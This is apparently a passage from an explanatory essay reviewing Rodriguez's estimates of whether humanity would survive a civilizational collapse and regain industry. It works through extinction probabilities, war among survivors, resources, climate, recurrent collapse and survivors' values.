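| Groups | Chance that each dies out | Extinction, if independent | Extinction, with a 5% common shock |
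|---|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | 0.03% | 5.03% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% | 48% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 0.02% | 5.02% |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% | 21% |

Rodriguez considered 90% the highest plausible figure for a group of 10,000, and 80% for a group of 100,000. She acknowledged that her calculation understates the risk if the groups' fates are linked. For example, a nuclear winter would affect everyone to some degree, and survivors everywhere might be too traumatized and distrustful to cooperate. She still thought it fair to assume the groups' fates were independent in the third case, because the groups would be small, isolated and exposed to different local dangers, such as droughts and earthquakes. Even in 1931, the deadliest year for natural disasters in the past century, such disasters killed just under 0.2% of humanity.

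Uncertainty about *p* has the same effect as a common shock. Suppose there is a 90% chance that each of 800 groups faces a 99% risk of dying out, and a 10% chance that the world is so hostile that each faces a 99.99% risk. The chance of extinction is then about 9%, even if no disaster ever strikes two groups at once.

This may explain why she put the risk in the third case at 10–30%, far higher than her formula gives. She expected many small, scattered groups, for which the formula gives a risk close to zero even if 99% of them fail. Nearly all of the risk she estimated must therefore come from dangers that the groups share, or from doubts about the overall analysis, and she calculated neither. One commenter asked her to explain where the remaining risk came from, and suggested that the best reason for doubt was that no industrial civilization has ever collapsed worldwide.

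Another commenter noticed a tension in the first two cases. Rodriguez called it implausible that 99% of groups would die out, but she also expected violence and hunger to reduce four billion people to 10–100 million. If 50 million are left, each person had a 98.75% chance of dying. The objection weakens her argument more than her conclusion, because 50 million people are still far more than the 800,000 in her third case.

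### War among the survivors

Rodriguez discussed weapons of mass destruction only in the second case. She found it hard to imagine that people who couldn't restore their water supply would manage to use nuclear weapons, or that anyone could target hundreds of scattered bands. She made an exception for survivors crowded into one region, such as Australia. One side might then use nuclear weapons without realizing that the fallout could make the region uninhabitable for everyone.

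Michael Aird, whom Rodriguez thanks for comments on the work, asked whether her verdicts assumed that no such war would follow or were meant to hold even if one did. Aird roughly agreed with the first version but was much less certain of the second, because groups that lack power and transport at first may get them back within years or decades. They might regain the ability to use terrible weapons before they rebuilt treaties, chains of command or courts. A partial collapse could even be more dangerous than a complete one, since some groups would never have lost that ability.

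Aird also doubted that people would stop fighting once there was enough to eat, because leaders want power and, after billions of deaths, many survivors would want revenge. Another commenter added that two groups that both prefer peace may still fight if each fears the other is about to attack. Rodriguez doesn't address these motives when she argues that violence fades once food is sufficient. But Aird agreed with her that conventional fighting was unlikely to wipe out humanity.

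One commenter thought most of the extinction risk from war would come from a future war with far larger arsenals, in which attackers used millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of biological weapons, and billions of drones that hunt down survivors. These attackers would be deliberately killing the isolated groups on which Rodriguez's argument depends.

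## Would industrial civilization return?

In her draft on recovery, Rodriguez estimated a 97% to 99.99% chance that the survivors' descendants would regain technological civilization if they had been reduced to hunting and gathering. She wrote the draft between October 2019 and April 2020, and when she posted it in 2022 she warned that parts of it were likely to be "substantially wrong". By then she thought stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years, but she didn't give a new estimate.

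### Farming began many times, industry once

After the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago, people in several parts of the world independently took up farming within about 5,000 years of each other. The leading explanation is that farming needed a mild, stable climate. Rodriguez concluded that foragers with a suitable climate would soon farm again, perhaps within years.

Industrialization began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. This could mean that Britain was extraordinarily lucky, or it could mean very little, because goods and ideas already traveled so widely that British methods reached other countries before anyone there could invent their own. The Americas were more isolated. In the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill observes that people there had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 but were not close to industrial technology.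 Nobody knows whether or when they would have industrialized without European colonization.

Some historians think other societies came close to industrializing. The Romans mined more and more coal, traded widely and recognized property rights. In China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), people built blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery, and farm output grew faster than the population. Growth stalled in the thirteenth century as the dynasty fell. Rodriguez took these cases as some evidence that the conditions for industry are not very rare.

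In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), Baum, Armstrong and colleagues looked at much the same cases and drew nearly the opposite lesson. The Chinese, Greeks, Indians and Romans all had learned societies and large trading networks, but none of them industrialized. One explanation for Britain's success is that labor there was expensive while energy and capital were cheap, so it paid to invent machines. Another is that British entrepreneurs could draw on the scientific revolution and had institutions that let them operate freely. If industry needed all these conditions at once, it might take a very long time to return.

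Baum and colleagues drew their probability curves by hand to stress that their conclusions were tentative. They thought farming would very probably return if people lost it, but that industry was about equally likely to return or to be lost permanently. Hanson is one of the paper's fourteen authors, though in 2008 he expected humanity to regain its present productivity within twenty thousand years.

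Knowing that industry was possible would give survivors one advantage over the Romans and the Song. A commenter on Rodriguez's draft thought this could cut the whole recovery to about 200 years. Ancient rulers spent their surplus on monuments because they saw little point in paying for inventions, but a ruler who had seen the remains of cannons and aircraft might be more willing to fund new inventions.

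### From 10,000 years to a probability

Rodriguez treated the arrival of industry in a farming society as a random event that is equally likely in every year. Her best guess was that it would take 10,000 years on average, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000 years. For a pessimistic version, she supposed that only one in ten reruns of history would have produced industry as early as ours did. The average then rises to 90,000 years. (The two baselines don't quite match. She meant the first to represent an even chance of industrializing as early as we did, which took about 10,000 years, and that implies an average of about 14,400.)

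She then estimated how much faster or slower things would go the second time. A factor of 2 means twice as fast, and a factor below 1 means slower.

| What would be different | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Knowledge | 1.1 | 2 |
| Population | 1.1 | 3 |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 | 10 |
| Aversion to technology | 0.9 | 1 |
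| **All five multiplied** | **2.7** | **90** |

A footnote to the draft says that Rodriguez added the factors, which would give a range of 8.6 to 17.5, but her published range of 3 to 90 comes from multiplying them. Dividing the baselines by the published range gives 100 to 3,700 years for the best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years for the pessimistic one.

The last step was to compare these times with the time humanity has before something natural kills it off. Rodriguez didn't print a formula, but this one reproduces the percentages in her table if the slowest speed-up is a round 3:

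P = 1/(1 + T/E)

Here T is the average time to recovery and E is the average time to natural extinction. In the formula, recovery and extinction are random events with chances of 1/T and 1/E in any year. The chance that recovery comes first is 1/T divided by the sum of 1/T and 1/E, which simplifies to the expression above.

| Average recovery time | P if E is 870,000 years | P if E is 14,000 years |
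|---|---|---|
| 3,300 years (best guess, slowest speed-up) | 99.6% | 81% |
| 30,000 years (pessimistic, slowest speed-up) | 97% | 32% |
| 165,000 years (pessimistic, without the institutions factor) | 84% | 8% |

The first two rows are Rodriguez's, and the second depends heavily on the choice of E. Both values of E come from upper limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put on the natural extinction rate. If the rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, our species would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving its first 200,000 years. So 14,000 years is a safe lower limit for E but a very poor best guess, and the 32% is a lower limit for the pessimistic case.

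The rate of one extinction per 870,000 years is also an upper limit, but with a less demanding standard of proof. At that rate, the genus *Homo* would have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving the two million years since it appeared. However, the genus survived even though some of its species, such as the Neanderthals, did not. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) used our own species' record alone, with a standard rule for events that have never happened, and got a rate of about 1 in 600,000 a year. At that rate, the pessimistic case gives a 95% chance of recovery.

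Baum also argued that we can learn little about modern civilization from this long record, because our ancestors had no power grids or global supply chains for a natural disaster to break. This objection has less force here, since survivors who forage or farm would live rather like those ancestors. The number of survivors matters more. Baum and colleagues doubted that a population confined to small, remote islands could last for thousands of years.

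A bigger problem is that this calculation assumes everyone who survives long enough will industrialize, so people can fail to recover only by dying out. It gives no chance to the future Bostrom had in mind, in which people live on indefinitely without rebuilding. To allow for that, one can multiply P by the chance that nothing permanently blocks recovery. If that chance is 50%, roughly what Baum and colleagues suggested for industry, Rodriguez's 97% becomes 48%.

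### The institutions factor

Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values. Rodriguez pointed out that religious norms and political forms have lasted for centuries or millennia, far longer than most tools. She also asked how much sooner people would have got through the Middle Ages if they had understood the scientific method. But she called this part of her argument "very speculative".

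Without this factor, the other four multiply to between 0.54 and 9, so survivors might take longer than the first time. The slowest pessimistic case increases from 33,000 to about 165,000 years (last row of the table). Even then, recovery remains likely unless the natural extinction rate is close to its upper limit.

There is a good reason to leave it out, at least in the worst cases. Rodriguez's argument for survival relied heavily on subsistence farmers, and Baum and colleagues thought such survivors would be less likely to pass on the scientific outlook that may have helped Britain industrialize. It also seems unlikely that a society could forget how to grow crops and still keep its property law.

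The knowledge factor seems too pessimistic if recovery is fast and too optimistic if it is slow. About 80,000 libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. People who could read the books would not need to rediscover germs or crop rotation. But Rodriguez expected books to last only for centuries even in dry places, and in her pessimistic scenario recovery takes between 1,000 and 33,000 years. Ruins last longer but may not teach people enough. Even with the Pantheon still standing, Europeans mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824.

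Small populations also tend to lose skills. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, and a small group has few exceptional pupils to make up for it. So the chance of recovery is probably highest in the first few generations, then falls as books rot and skills disappear. Baum and colleagues drew their curve for industry with this shape, but Rodriguez gave every year in her model the same chance of recovery.

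### Coal, oil and metal

The best-known argument that a collapse would be permanent is that survivors would lack the resources to rebuild. This worried Bostrom, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle had already made the argument in 1964. He wrote that once the coal, oil and rich ores were gone, no species could climb from primitive conditions to advanced technology, and that each planet therefore gets only one chance.

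The argument is weakest for metals. Most of the metal people have mined is now in cities and landfills, often in a more useful form than ore. Some of it would be hard to reuse, since even medieval European forges couldn't get hot enough to melt iron. But a machinist in the 1980s built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, and many others have since done the same.

Sulfur is similar. Industry needs it to make sulfuric acid, and people have already taken most of the sulfur in easily accessible volcanic deposits. Survivors could get it by roasting pyrite, or fool's gold, which is common. Rodriguez took much of this from Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge*, and judged that leftover goods would probably more than make up for the loss of natural resources.

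Energy is the harder problem. Rodriguez's main reply was that plenty of coal still lies near the surface. The North Antelope Rochelle Mine, a surface mine in the United States, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. That shows there is enough coal, but the miners there have modern machines, and survivors would have to start with hand tools. The coal must also still be there when they need it. A Happier World, in a video script based on MacAskill's book, warns that easily accessible coal is disappearing rapidly and that 80 million survivors would find it "incredibly hard" to industrialize without it, but still concludes that humanity would probably recover.

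Without coal, survivors could use wind, water or charcoal, which is renewable and burns hotter than coal, but getting enough energy from these sources would be difficult. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill produced just over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a little more than half the energy that supports an average American. Baum and colleagues were more hopeful about hydropower, which yields a lot of energy for the effort of building it, at least with modern methods.

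Dartnell is less optimistic about reindustrializing than Rodriguez's use of his work might suggest. MacAskill (2022) recommended one of Dartnell's essays on Twitter as one of the few detailed treatments of recovery, and added that it "unfortunately concludes" that industrializing again without fossil fuels would be difficult.

Whether "difficult" means slow or impossible matters more than any of the details. In Rodriguez's model, scarce resources can at worst halve the speed of recovery. A commenter on her draft replied that scarcity might prevent recovery altogether. If fuel and minerals cost more, the economy may never grow faster than the population. Each improvement then feeds more people without making anyone richer, and nobody has the surplus to build an industry. Economists call this a Malthusian trap, and farming societies spent most of their history in one. Rodriguez expected survivors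 to escape such traps with the help of books. Books would help if ignorance caused the trap, but if the cause were expensive energy, survivors could know what to build and still be unable to afford it.

### A climate that no longer suits farming

Rodriguez later worried that warming could hinder the return of farming, which she had considered the safest step. Temperatures could stay high for hundreds of thousands of years, and the heat might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers.

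Baum and colleagues expected the climate to cool slowly once most emissions stopped. Before the next glacial period, it might again resemble the climate in which farming began, though it may be less stable. Past emissions may also delay that glacial period by 30,000 to 500,000 years, giving people longer to rebuild. Baum and colleagues couldn't tell whether emissions would help or hurt on balance.

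If people missed this warm period, the next suitable one might be far away. Warm periods have occurred roughly every 100,000 years and lasted around 15,000. Humans have probably had the intelligence for farming during three of them, but started it in only one. On that very thin evidence, the average wait would be about 300,000 years. With a natural extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, humanity would have a 29% chance of dying out in that time.

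A short warm period also leaves little time for industry to develop. If industrializing takes 90,000 years on average, as Rodriguez pessimistically estimates, and nothing speeds it up, a farming society has only a 15% chance of doing so within 15,000 years. If the ice then ended farming, the society's descendants would have to start again.

### Falling more than once

All these estimates concern a single collapse. Rodriguez thought there might be enough resources to rebuild once or a few times, but was much less sure there would be enough to rebuild many times. That possible shortage is the danger in what Bostrom called recurrent collapse.

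If each recovery has the 97% chance from Rodriguez's pessimistic case, humanity has an 84% chance of recovering from five collapses in a row. But suppose each civilization uses up more of the good deposits, so each recovery takes twice as long as the last. If the first takes 30,000 years, the fifth takes 480,000, and the chance of recovering all five times drops to 40%. The doubling is made up, but it shows how someone could accept Rodriguez's figure for the next collapse and still expect a permanent one eventually. Baum and colleagues leaned towards expecting each new civilization to be smaller than the last, mainly because of fossil fuels, but allowed that accumulated knowledge, scrap metal and improved crops could make them larger.

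Rodriguez's formula also leaves out the chance that people destroy themselves while they are rebuilding. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues excluded man-made dangers from their estimates because our ancestors never faced them. The formula can include them as a third event in the race, with M as the average time until a man-made disaster ends the recovery for good:

P = 1/(1 + T/E + T/M)

If recovery takes 30,000 years, a man-made risk of only 1 in 30,000 a year would reduce the chance of recovery from 97% to 49%.

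Foragers and early farmers could hardly pose even that much danger to the whole species, unless they got hold of weapons left over from before the collapse. One commenter on Rodriguez's draft thought such weapons might be easier to reach after a collapse because so few people would be left to guard them. Most of the danger would come when a society had nearly recovered. *Extinction of the human species* adds that further breakthroughs will probably make even more devastating weapons possible. A rebuilt civilization would face those too.

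### Recovery with worse values

Several writers think recovery is likely and worry more about what kind of society would emerge. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord lists "unrecoverable collapse" among the ways humanity could lose its potential. But according to Baum, both Ord and Bostrom briefly argue that survivors would very probably recover fully in most cases. Haydn Belfield, whose research Rodriguez drew on, wrote the chapter on recovery in Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse*. In a comment on the script by A Happier World, he summarized the chapter as arguing that an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely, though nobody can rule it out, and that the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world.

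A commenter on Rodriguez's draft worried that survivors might have worse values, for example after decades of violence in which the least trusting people did best. The commenter feared that a recovered society could then use AI to make those values permanent. Considering this and the other dangers, the commenter guessed that such catastrophes would reduce humanity's long-term potential by something like 10%.

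Rodriguez considered one change in values, a lasting rejection of technology by people who blamed it for the disaster. She found it implausible because every group would have to reject technology indefinitely, and any group that adopted it would gain an advantage. This reasoning does not rule out cruelty or tyranny, since a brutal society can industrialize too.

The worry about values assumes that present ones are worth preserving. Another of Rodriguez's readers wasn't sure that today's political systems are very good, and thought survivors might easily match or improve on them. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, goes further in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). According to Kilian's (2025) review in The Tyee, Kemp sees big cities and monuments as the ego trips of gangsters and racketeers, and finds that some "dark ages" were oddly happy. But Kemp is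 still worried about the next collapse. According to his publisher, Penguin (2025), he warns that we must bring today's global system under democratic control or risk a "final collapse".
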